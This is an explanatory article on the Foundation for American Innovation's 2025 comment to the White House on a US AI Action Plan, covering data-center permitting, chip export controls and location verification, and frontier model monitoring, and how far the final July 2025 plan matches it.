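# The Foundation for American Innovation's 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan

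## January to March 2025: the White House request and the Foundation's argument

*Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) is a public comment on US artificial intelligence (AI) policy by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank. The Foundation filed it on 14 March 2025, after the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should contain. Its author, the economist Samuel Hammond, wanted the government to remove rules that slow the development of AI, power plants and data centers. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and close federal monitoring of the most advanced AI systems. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its own plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The plan covers much of the same ground, but how far the two documents agree and whether the submission influenced the plan are separate questions.

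### The request

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which commits the country to sustaining and enhancing its "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days, until 22 July, to produce an action plan for that purpose. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered that goal.

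The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then sought ideas through a request for information, a formal invitation to submit comments, which the agency need not follow. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February, set out the terms. Any individual or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages by the end of 15 March. Suggested topics included chips, data centers, energy, safety standards, procurement and export controls. Each response had to include a sentence permitting the government to reuse its contents "without attribution".

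That sentence let officials use an idea, or even a phrase, from a comment without crediting it, so a missing credit doesn't show that the comment had no influence. Resemblance is also weak evidence of influence, because so many people were writing about the same subjects. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 responses, even after staff at NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

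When the White House (2025) released the comments in April, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, spoke of their "huge volume". According to the Foundation for American Innovation's quarterly update (2025), Kratsios had once sat on the Foundation's board, and its executive director, Zach Graves, had led a coalition letter to the Senate supporting Kratsios's nomination. So the Foundation knew the head of the office that was collecting the comments, but this doesn't show whether anyone there used Hammond's submission.

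### The Foundation and the author

The Foundation began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs. Graves and Johnson (2023) recalled in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* that its early purpose was to hold events for Washington and Silicon Valley, "two worlds that often misunderstand each other". It used the name Lincoln Network until 25 April 2023, and its main offices are now in Washington. The major supporters listed on its website include well-known funders of the American right, such as the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, the more centrist Hewlett and Knight foundations, and a few technology groups, among them the Ethereum Foundation. No AI developer is named, but the list gives no amounts and ends with "many others".

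The Foundation is a right-leaning organization with ties to both the conservative movement and the technology industry. In early 2025, it announced a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for policy professionals in Washington and co-hosted events with the startup investor Y Combinator. During the same period, one of its senior fellows helped launch a project on family and technology with partners that included the Heritage Foundation.

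The Foundation published and filed the submission, but the positions in it are Hammond's, and a colleague might reject any of them. The Foundation "generally does not take positions as an institution". Under what it calls an open voice policy, its staff may hold and publish their own views and disagree in public, provided this is consistent with the Foundation's work, values and mission.

Two people at the Foundation answered the request, despite the limit of one response per institution. Joshua Levine's submission, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), followed a day after Hammond's and dealt only with copyright. Levine called copyright lawsuits "the greatest impediment to American AI progress" and wanted Congress to declare all AI training a fair use, the legal exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Hammond took the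 same side but gave the issue only one line, and he began his recommendations with energy policy.

Hammond wrote the submission in the first person, and Graves's quarterly update credits it to him. He was then the Foundation's chief economist, and by 2026 he was also its director of AI policy (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Earlier he had run social policy at the Niskanen Center, another think tank, and worked as an economist for the Canadian government. State capacity, meaning a government's practical ability to know what is happening and carry out its decisions, is a recurring subject of the submission. It was also part of Hammond's portfolio when Lincoln Network hired him.

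Much of the Foundation's argument was twenty months old. In July 2023, OSTP under Biden had asked for ideas on a national AI strategy. Hammond's *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023) responded with three concerns: the distinct risks of very general AI, rivalry with foreign adversaries, and institutions that fail to adapt. The paper already called for more money to enforce chip export controls, controls on the chips themselves, and AI tools for government lawyers.

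In 2023, however, Hammond had proposed a far stricter remedy for the most powerful systems. He set a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model, which was about ten times the estimates at the time for OpenAI's GPT-4. Any company planning to exceed it would have had to register the training run in advance with an agency that oversaw outside safety audits. He also thought it might become prudent for the leading developers to merge their efforts in a joint venture, partly to "arrest competitive arms-race dynamics". None of this is in the 2025 text, where he asked for voluntary standards and a duty to share information. He gave no reason for the change, but the new administration's hostility to Biden's rules is a plausible one. He had also come to prefer defining the models in question by what they can do rather than by the computing power used to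 train them.

### Three differences from the internet

Hammond argued that the United States leads in AI because it has a strong private technology sector, which grew up under laws that encouraged commercial use of the early internet and heavy investment in networks. By analogy, the country should avoid unnecessary regulation of AI and build power supplies and data centers fast. He endorsed this approach, but gave three reasons why the analogy with the internet is incomplete.

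Most obviously, America now has a competitor in China. It had no rival of comparable strength when it came to dominate the internet, so it could write the rules and export values such as openness and free expression along with them. Hammond considered second place "simply not an option", so he was interested in export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the advanced chips that train and run AI models. Hammond thought enforcement had many gaps, but he also thought that without the controls China might already have taken the lead, because it has less trouble supplying electricity.

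Hammond's next reason was that AI depends on the physical economy. Software and microelectronics grew up with little regulation, but AI needs power plants, and many of its most valuable uses are in robotics, materials and biology, where work requires permits and approvals. He also argued that AI could erode America's comparative advantage. Over forty years of deindustrialization, the United States has come to specialize in software, entertainment, higher education, management, law and finance, the sectors he expected AI to "disrupt and deflate". If AI makes office work cheap everywhere, skill at it is worth less, and the advantage passes to countries that can make and build things. American "innovation in bits" could then end up producing "innovation in atoms" in China.

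The last difference is the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Hammond meant AI that matches or surpasses expert humans "in arbitrary domains". He distinguished weak AGI, which could "substantially supplant cognitive labor performed behind a computer", from strong AGI, meaning "robustly superhuman" robotic systems that could, for example, assemble a car from scratch by following instructions. Forecasts put the arrival of weak AGI as early as 2026 and strong AGI in 2030. Later in the submission, he made a stronger prediction of his own, writing that AI seemed "likely to surpass human performance across most cognitive domains" within a year or two.

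Both dates very probably come from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In 2023 Hammond had named Metaculus as his source for the date of strong AGI, then 2032, and had quoted its assembly test. In early 2025 the median forecast was April 2030 on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and October 2026 on its *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The years match, but the forecasts for strong AGI were widely spread, with only even odds that the date would fall between October 2026 and April 2038.

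Hammond's definition is also more demanding than what the forecasters were predicting. The question's criteria, reproduced in Manifold's copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, require a system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. Every task on the list is one that at least some humans can complete. A machine could pass and still be far from being able to build a real car, or from being robustly superhuman at anything. The case for strong AGI by 2030 is therefore weaker than it appears in the submission.

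This damages the argument less than one might expect, because Hammond conceded that experts disagree widely and asked for policies "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios". Monitoring AI developers meets that standard well, since it has fairly little downside if AGI comes late. The case for emergency powers to speed up construction, which he also recommended, depends more on AGI arriving soon.

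The case for monitoring is based on how AI capabilities spread. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, comes from a handful of companies. As computing gets cheaper, other developers catch up, and some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company can cut off a dangerous customer of its online service but cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Hammond thought this spread was probably unavoidable. By monitoring frontier models, a government can at least learn early which capabilities will later be widely available. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently described their best models as close to having chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities for which the companies' own policies call for robust safeguards before any public release.

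Hammond looked to an existing body to do the testing, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the Commerce Department, which worked on voluntary standards and evaluated models for national security risks. (The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.) He distinguished this work from "AI ethics", which in his view often meant making models "parrot politically correct viewpoints". The distinction suited an administration whose own order demanded AI free from "ideological bias".

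### Less regulation and more government capacity

These premises led Hammond to favor looser rules, mostly in energy, construction, transportation, manufacturing and health care. He also hoped the government would get better at tracing chips overseas, following what frontier developers can do, and using AI inside federal agencies. These goals are compatible, since the government can require fewer permits for power plants while gathering more information about new models. Hammond did not oppose public spending as such. A month earlier, in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2025), he had told a House committee that "robust federal science funding is indispensable".

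He tied the two halves together by arguing that the rapid spread of AI could overwhelm institutions even if nobody misused it. Cheap AI lawyers could swamp the courts, AI-designed drugs could swamp the clinical trial process, and machine-written comments could swamp the agencies that invite them. Hammond compared the effect to an email inbox without a spam filter. He wrote that the danger is manageable "if and only if" the public sector adopts AI as fast as the private sector does.

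But an agency with better tools also enforces better, and many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. Hammond's example was Tesla, which had to recall its self-driving software for rolling through stop signs, as human drivers do every day. Near-perfect enforcement makes the same rules much stricter without anyone having voted for the change. A more capable government therefore needs lighter or better-designed rules, so building that capacity partly depends on deregulation. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), Hammond later described drug approval reform in these terms, as a matter "not of regulating less but regulating differently".

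The fit is poorer on AI companies themselves. Hammond wanted the administration to bring back, in narrower form, the requirement that developers of powerful models report to the government. That requirement was part of Biden's order, which the administration had revoked eight weeks earlier. A compulsory report is regulation, however light, and the request he was answering had just said that Biden's order "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI".

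Timing is the harder problem, because a president can waive a rule in an afternoon, but hiring inspectors, replacing old computer systems and teaching agencies to use AI takes years. If deregulation succeeds first, private use of AI will outpace the government's, and under Hammond's "if and only if" condition, the risks will no longer be manageable. The submission doesn't provide for slowing down if that happens. The implied reason is rivalry with China, since a pause would give up the lead. A reader who accepts that premise will probably accept the risk too. Hammond was also concerned about this rivalry in 2023, but he still left room for collective restraint among American developers.

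## March 2025: what the submission proposed on power, chips and AI security

### Power and data centers

Hammond argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's submission that the United States had fallen far behind China on electricity. He wrote that China added "429 GW of net new energy generation" in 2024, 21% more than the year before, while total US generation had hardly grown since 2008.

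The number is genuine, but it measures capacity (the most that power plants can produce at any moment), not generation (the electricity they produce over a year). Wang (2025), in *Monthly China Energy Update*, gives both the 429 GW and the 21% as figures for new capacity. This is consistent with official data. Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity up 14.6 pct in 2024* (2025) puts total capacity at 3.35 billion kilowatts, which implies an increase of about 427 GW.

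The difference matters because wind and solar, which usually run well below full output, made up 83% of the additions. Chinese generation rose by 4.6% according to the official data in Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024*, and by 5.7% on the estimate that Wang uses. That increase is roughly what 47 to 61 GW of plants would produce running around the clock at full output. Reading Hammond's figure as generation therefore overstates China's gain by a factor of seven to nine. The gain was still very large, but it came mostly from wind and solar, while Hammond wanted "baseload" plants, which run constantly.

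Hammond blamed environmental law for much of the delay in the United States. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they approve or fund it. He wanted categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of projects from detailed review, for AI data centers, the power sources beside them, and related projects such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants. For projects that still needed review, he proposed programmatic assessments, in which an agency studies a type of project once and reuses the analysis at each site.

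The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also asked for exclusions in its response to the White House, but its examples were more modest: design work, site surveys, buying materials, and building on land that earlier projects had already disturbed. These are easier to defend in court because the exclusions exist for activities without significant environmental effects, and it would be hard to describe a huge data center with its own power plants that way.

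Hammond also proposed using national security exemptions from the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, along with NEPA's provision for emergencies. An exemption removes a requirement altogether, which goes further than a quick review. But the sections he cited from the air and water laws concern the federal government's own facilities, so they would do little for a private company. They better suit his proposal for secure Defense Department data centers. He would have built those under 10 U.S.C. § 2808, which lets the defense secretary carry out military construction that Congress has not authorized, once the president has declared a national emergency requiring the use of the armed forces.

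Projects need equipment as well as permits, and Hammond proposed using the Defense Production Act to secure it. Title I of the act lets the government move an order to the top of a supplier's list. Title III lets it finance production, and Hammond wanted to use it for lending arrangements with private companies that build power plants. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, by IFP's Tim Fist, describes the equipment shortages. Electrical transformers took one to two years to arrive, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Title I can move a data center ahead of other customers waiting for turbines, but it doesn't increase the number of turbines. Title III can add to the supply, but new factories and plants take years to build.

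The submission proposed using most of these powers in "Special Compute Zones", areas of federal land where companies could quickly build AI clusters of 5 GW or more. Each cluster would need the output of several nuclear power plants. Hammond wanted to create the zones through an executive order replacing Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which had opened federal land to data centers but required clean energy. A "Data Center Czar" would coordinate the work.

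IFP proposed zones with the same name and 5 GW threshold, but it would have offered faster permits and help with financing in return for security commitments. AI developers are racing one another, so a company that spends heavily on defenses against Chinese state hackers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. IFP's incentives were meant to make good security a sensible commercial decision. The requirements would start from existing defense and cloud-computing standards, and the government would help screen staff and test defenses. Hammond's zones carry no such condition. This is a gap by his own reasoning, because if rivalry with China justifies emergency powers, it makes little sense to speed up construction of a cluster whose models China can steal.

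Some free-market groups rejected the emergency framing altogether. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, blamed the power shortage on regulation and monopoly utilities, and called for "stronger markets, not panicked interventions". It wanted data centers to be free to choose their electricity supplier, and it wanted faster grid connections, which typically take five years for new power plants. These changes would help every large user of electricity and would not require a president to declare an emergency, but they would probably come too late for anyone who expects AGI by 2030.

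### Export controls

Hammond wrote that the controls on chip sales to China had "failed to curtail China's access to frontier AI capabilities" but had "tangibly limited" the computing capacity China could build. Both can be true, since a company with few chips may still train a strong model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had just done something like that with its R1 model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, put DeepSeek only about six months behind the leading American systems in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). Restricted chips were also reaching China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in 100,000 of them in 2024, with a plausible range of tens of thousands to a million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, which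 is hard to reconcile with the open sale of restricted chips in Shenzhen and the fraud charges in Singapore described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Hammond's own evidence was weaker. He noted that China, Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia together accounted for just under half of Nvidia's revenue, but a chip sold to a company in Taiwan may well end up in an American data center.

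The best evidence for the second claim comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said, in a remark that IFP quotes, that the company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". Smuggling also supports the claim. One researcher told *The Economist* that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI, and buyers would hardly have gone to such trouble if legal supplies had been adequate. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls.

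R Street Institute thought DeepSeek showed that export controls could not hold back Chinese research, and wanted the administration to limit them. IAPS instead blamed the loose first version of the controls, from 2022, and wanted to tighten them. The controls seem to have reduced the amount of computing in China more than the quality of its best models, so on this evidence it is too strong to say that they failed.

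Hammond sided with those who wanted tighter rules and proposed adding two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the newer B20, to the controlled list. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the existing limits did not cover it. The H20 is worse than the restricted H100 for the initial training of models, but according to IFP it runs trained models 20% faster because it moves data to and from memory more quickly. It moves 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and 1.6 for the best Chinese chip. Reasoning models such as R1 do much of their computing while they answer a question, so chips like the H20 had become more valuable since the government wrote its rules.

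Most of his other proposals were about enforcement. According to Hammond, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff and two inspection officers for all of China. He proposed about $25 million a year for five years to modernize the agency's computer systems, along with more technical staff and inspectors. That is very little compared with the value of the trade BIS polices. IFP mentioned a single shipment of smuggled chips worth almost twice the agency's budget for export enforcement.

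He also wanted to pay whistleblowers a percentage of any fine that resulted from their information, which would cost the government nothing unless it caught someone. A certification program would require chip distributors to use approved shipping companies that had promised to report suspicious customers. This would leave a gap further down the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a few large distributors sell mostly to a scattered network of small resellers, who then supply the final customers.

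A Chinese company can also rent chips over the internet instead of importing them. Hammond wanted the government to treat remote access to controlled chips in "Tier 2" countries as an illegal export. The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, sorted the world into tiers. It put few limits on chip sales to close allies, capped sales to most other countries (Tier 2), and almost entirely barred sales to China and other adversaries. Small orders were largely exempt from the caps. A company in most countries could receive up to 1,700 advanced chips without a license, and IFP pointed out that smugglers could therefore obtain 100,000 by setting up 60 shell companies.

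Hammond suggested using the rule to try out location verification, a technical check of where an exported chip is. Exporters could sell to countries suspected of passing chips on to China, such as Singapore and Malaysia, if the chips supported the check. Chips sold to American users would be exempt. IFP similarly suggested a much lower cap for companies in smuggling hotspots unless their chips had such features.

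### How to check where a chip is

Hammond wanted a feasibility study and a central BIS registry of exported chips before any trial. IAPS made nearly the same request on the same day, so a government study of this kind would not by itself show that either submission had prompted it.

The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. An advanced AI chip holds a secret key that identifies it. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with the key, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 150 km of distance:

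maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 km away. It might be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, but it can't be in China.

Light is slower in optical fiber, at about 200 km per millisecond, so at that speed the same reply would put the chip within 400 km. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains that the advantage of using the speed of light in a vacuum is that a smuggler can't exceed it, even with a private fiber line or a radio link that is faster than the ordinary internet.

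A slow reply proves much less. The chip may be far away, or the reply may have been delayed by congestion, a roundabout route or the owner's deliberate interference. IAPS gives an example in which round trips between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A slow reply therefore leaves open whether a chip is in China or somewhere else. Based on real measurements, IAPS thought that chips that really were near a server might fail a strict test more than half the time.

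Loosening the time limit spares honest owners but helps smugglers. With a limit of 20 milliseconds, a chip could pass from up to 3,000 km away, and parts of southern China are that close to Singapore. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, which makes reply times more regular. In simulations, the system caught every attempt to relay answers over fiber from 300 km away, but with default 5G settings it did so only from 2,000 km. This design requires new hardware, while the simpler version needs only a software update and a network of servers, which Avellar and Grunewald price at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

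No version of location verification works until the chip is plugged in and connected to a network, so it can't track a shipment in transit, when much of the smuggling happens. The registry matters because it tells BIS where a chip should be running. If a chip that should be in Malaysia never responds quickly from there, inspectors know where to go.

Nvidia objected publicly in August 2025, after the Chinese authorities questioned it about the security of its chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that any built-in way to disable a chip remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a government backdoor in which researchers found serious flaws. But the argument is mostly about kill switches, and checking a chip's location by timing its reply requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, as Transformer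 pointed out. The check also doesn't reveal what the customer is computing. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports a bill to require location checks, quoted Nvidia's statement that such software was "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since begun building an optional version.

Two of the industry's worries are harder to dismiss. The first is that foreign customers may distrust a chip that sends any information to Americans and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The second is that location checks could lead to more intrusive controls. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) mentions experts who feared this, and IAPS does discuss chips that would stop working if their location could not be verified. Hammond mentioned "related mechanisms for enhanced end-user controls" without specifying them. But his immediate request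 was milder than the dispute suggests. It was close to what trade associations called for when they opposed the bill in July 2025, which was to review technical feasibility first.

### Monitoring frontier AI

Hammond proposed voluntary testing and mandatory reporting for the most capable AI systems. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) would continue to run the tests, which would have to cover foreign open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, as well as American ones. AISI can test open-weight models without their developers' cooperation because the weights are public.

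He proposed a second job for the institute, which he called "Open Source Diplomacy". AISI would inspect the training code and data of American open-weight models for hidden backdoors and contamination, then certify the models as safe for uses such as foreign power grids and hospitals. The 280 members of its consortium would act as "de facto embassies" for American standards, competing with European regulation and Chinese exports. But no one could guarantee that the models were safe. IFP, which also favored American open models, wrote that there was "no reliable way of detecting" backdoors in them. An agency with orders to promote exports would also have a reason to inspect the models less thoroughly.

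The compulsory part centers on an AI Operations Center, a round-the-clock "Situational Awareness" room that would follow frontier developments and assess risks as they appeared. A senior National Security Council staff member would coordinate its creation, and the FBI and the defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies would take part. The center would get up-to-date information from AI companies under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry.

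Hammond wanted to narrow Biden's reporting rule by basing it on a model's measured capability instead of the computation used to train it, for which the old threshold was 10²⁶ operations in most cases. AISI and the national laboratories would work with industry on tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a public tracker would show the best results so far for open and closed models. A company would have to report only if its model significantly improved on those results.

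A capability test has clear advantages over counting operations. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so a fixed computation threshold soon catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones. A capability test would also spare small companies that are only catching up. But a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, and can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. Hammond kept the old order's language covering companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models, and a capability test can't identify those companies in advance. The government would need another trigger for early warning, such as a company's own forecast or its planned computation.

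The free-market objection to Hammond's plan is that it is compulsory. The R Street Institute does not discuss section 705 in its comments, but its principles count against the plan. It asks agencies to enforce existing law when problems arise instead of issuing broad new rules based on "hypothetical harms", and it wants standards to stay voluntary. On this view, a reporting duty treats developers as suspects before anyone has been hurt, and a power to collect information can grow into a power to approve products.

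Hammond's answer rests partly on the design of his proposal. R Street also advises regulators to look at the outputs of AI systems rather than their inputs, and a capability test does this better than a computation threshold. Existing law also applies only after the harm, which may be too late for a biological weapon, and downloadable models will later be able to do what the best models can do today. Reporting would still leave the company free to release its product. This is a good case for a narrow duty on a few large developers, but a weaker one for section 705 as he proposed to use it, because he set no limits on what the Operations Center could demand and did not say how it would protect trade secrets.

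### Overloaded institutions

Hammond considered the overload of public institutions perhaps the most underrated near-term danger, and close monitoring would do little about it. Courts, drug regulators and rule-making agencies rely on the effort it takes to approach them, and AI could remove most of that effort. Hammond compared the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests knocks a website offline, but he expected the damage to come from "appropriate use at unprecedented scale".

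His remedy was for government to adopt AI as fast as the private sector, which meant undoing Biden-era rules. He complained that these rules had required several stages of approval for even rudimentary AI systems. He wanted agencies to review how ready they were for AGI, much as banks had to rethink voice verification once AI could clone a customer's voice. He also suggested that lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission use AI to search through evidence. His proposals on procurement, science, jobs and surveillance partly serve the same end.

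The remedy works best where reading is the bottleneck. Software can sort 10,000 public comments, but a clinical trial needs patients and time, and a judge still has to hear the parties. Institutions can also filter submissions without AI. Courts can raise fees, and agencies can limit who may file and how much, as the White House did in the request Hammond was answering.

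## July 2025: the submission compared with the final plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies for keeping the United States ahead in AI, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The recommendations do not bind the agencies and rely on their existing funding and legal powers.

Dean Ball, who drafted most of the plan at OSTP, called it a "'should' type document" in an interview he gave after leaving, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The day the plan was released, President Trump also signed three executive orders on data center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that these orders do bind agencies.

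The table compares Hammond's main proposals with the text of the plan in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| Hammond's proposal | Action Plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA exclusions for data centers and their power sources | New exclusions for data center work with no significant environmental effect | Close, but narrower |
| Government tests of American and foreign models | Tests of both | Close |
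| Robotic laboratories | Investment in automated labs, no sum given | Close |
| Focused research organizations | Long-term agreements to support them | Close |
| Guidance opening retraining services to workers threatened by AI | Guidance to help states identify such workers | Close |
| Rapid adoption of AI by agencies | Access for all staff whose work could benefit | Close |
| Special Compute Zones on federal land | Federal land, but no zones | Partial |
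| Location verification: a study, a chip registry and a trial | An instruction to "explore" it | Partial |
| More chip inspectors and intelligence sharing | More monitoring abroad, with help from intelligence agencies | Partial |
| About $25 million a year to modernize BIS | Nothing | None |
| Controls on the H20 and B20 chips | Nothing | None |
| Emergency exemptions from environmental laws | Nothing, though lighter rules | None |
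| Compulsory reporting and an AI Operations Center | Nothing | None |
| Defense of fair use for training data | Nothing | None |
| Review of AI-enabled surveillance | Nothing | None |

### Science, jobs and AI in government

In the Foundation for American Innovation's submission, Hammond proposed that the Department of Energy build robotic laboratories that make and test new materials around the clock. He put the cost at $20 million to $40 million. He also cited an estimate of about $100 million for converting the department's physics and chemistry data into a form suitable for training AI, though he thought private partners could make it much cheaper. The White House plan also recommended automated laboratories, in fields from materials science to neuroscience, but gave no dollar figure. Both documents support focused research organizations, teams set up outside the usual university structure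 to solve a particular scientific problem.

They differ more on open data. Hammond would have required a data-sharing plan in every federal grant proposal and free access to every federally funded paper as soon as it was published. The White House preferred an incentive, with reviewers considering the datasets from scientists' earlier grants when they apply for new ones, though it did want to require researchers to disclose non-sensitive, non-proprietary data that their AI models use. Hammond's more radical ideas are missing from the final plan. He proposed letting individual scientists apply for grants without a university's sponsorship, having agencies try out AI in peer review, and changing the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities own inventions made with federal money.

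One objection to the plan also applies to Hammond's science proposals. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Raj Korpan wrote that the administration was "gutting" the National Science Foundation while giving it much of the plan's work. The administration had canceled more than 1,600 of the agency's active grants. The robotic laboratories may suffer less than other projects because the Energy Department shares responsibility for them. But Hammond was also counting on the agency to reform how it awards grants, and the plan provides no new money to make up for the cuts.

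The submission and the final plan differ less in their proposals on jobs than in their beliefs about how AI will affect workers. The White House promised that AI would help workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Hammond doubted that anyone could promise this, since he expected market competition to decide how far AI replaces people. He compared AI with the "China Shock", the surge of imports that eliminated up to 2 million American manufacturing jobs. He expected AI to affect a wider range of places and incomes than the China Shock did, which would make it easier for people to find new work nearby, and he thought AI could also make retraining easier.

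Federal law already funds services for "dislocated workers", mostly people who have been laid off. Hammond wanted the Labor Department to clarify that people in occupations at high risk of automation also qualify. He proposed grants to test AI-assisted retraining, standard measures of whether displaced workers find new jobs, and better data from the notices that large employers must file before mass layoffs. The White House also called for guidance on eligibility and for retraining pilots. It relied on existing government surveys and a new AI Workforce Research Hub for data, and proposed no changes to the layoff notices.

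The plan goes further than the submission on access to AI in government. It mandates that agencies give language models, and training to use them, to every employee whose work could benefit, "to the maximum extent practicable". Hammond had asked for faster adoption but not for universal access. He was more concerned with how agencies approve software. FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for security, can clear a service for use across government, and he wanted a few general-purpose AI models to have similar approval. He also wanted quicker approval for low-risk tools and a stronger rule that one agency's approval counts for the others.

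The plan doesn't mention FedRAMP. Its nearest equivalent is a "procurement toolbox", run by the General Services Administration, from which any agency could choose among several models. This might solve the same problem, but only if an agency can use those models without repeating the security review.

### Permits, land and chips

The plan's NEPA exclusions apply to "data center-related actions" that normally have no significant effect on the environment. That wording fits IFP's modest examples, such as site surveys, better than Hammond's proposal to exempt data centers and the power plants beside them. The White House also wanted to reduce regulations under the clean air and water laws, while Hammond wanted to use national security exemptions from those laws. The phrase "national emergency" appears only once in the plan, in a passage on the military's access to commercial computing during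 a conflict.

Trump did replace Biden's order on AI infrastructure, as Hammond had requested. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, one of the orders Trump signed with the plan, revoked Biden's order and directed the commerce secretary to offer financial support to qualifying projects, possibly including loans and loan guarantees. This resembles the lending Hammond wanted under the Defense Production Act. The plan itself mentions that act only as a source of money for manufacturing technology.

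Federal land remained in the plan, but agencies only had to identify suitable sites. Ball told Statecraft that he had deliberately played land down because he didn't think it was "the rate-limiter" for construction. He also didn't want the government to be a landlord, since officials could write whatever conditions they liked into a lease. He was thinking of IFP's zones and their security requirements, but a later administration could have added conditions to Hammond's zones too.

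The plan's call to "explore" location verification is closer to the submission than it sounds, because Hammond's immediate request was for a feasibility study. Ball described the plan's position as a sincere view that the idea was "worth exploring", though he did not know whether the technology would create a security weakness. The plan omits the chip registry and the trial that Hammond wanted next. He had tied the trial to the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had rescinded by July, as CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) mentions.

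The White House proposed that the Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers divert chips. Commerce could then step up checks in high-risk countries, especially those without an American export control officer. Hammond had asked for intelligence sharing and more inspectors, so the proposal covers part of his enforcement agenda, but not the funding.

The plan deals with how to enforce the chip controls but, as Ball acknowledged, not with which chips they should cover, so it leaves out the H20 and B20 proposals. Including them would also have been awkward, because the government had lifted a ban on H20 sales to China that same month. The White House did want new controls on components of chip-making machines, which Hammond had not mentioned.

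### Monitoring, copyright and surveillance

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "pro-innovation, pro-science". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would examine adversaries' AI systems for foreign influence. Testing foreign models was therefore official policy seven weeks before the plan came out.

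The plan kept this work at CAISI, which would test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, compare American and foreign capabilities, and look for backdoors in adversaries' models. Hammond had wanted the institute to check American open-weight models for backdoors too, and vouch for the safe ones abroad. The plan supports open-weight models and AI exports, but it doesn't make CAISI responsible for certifying either.

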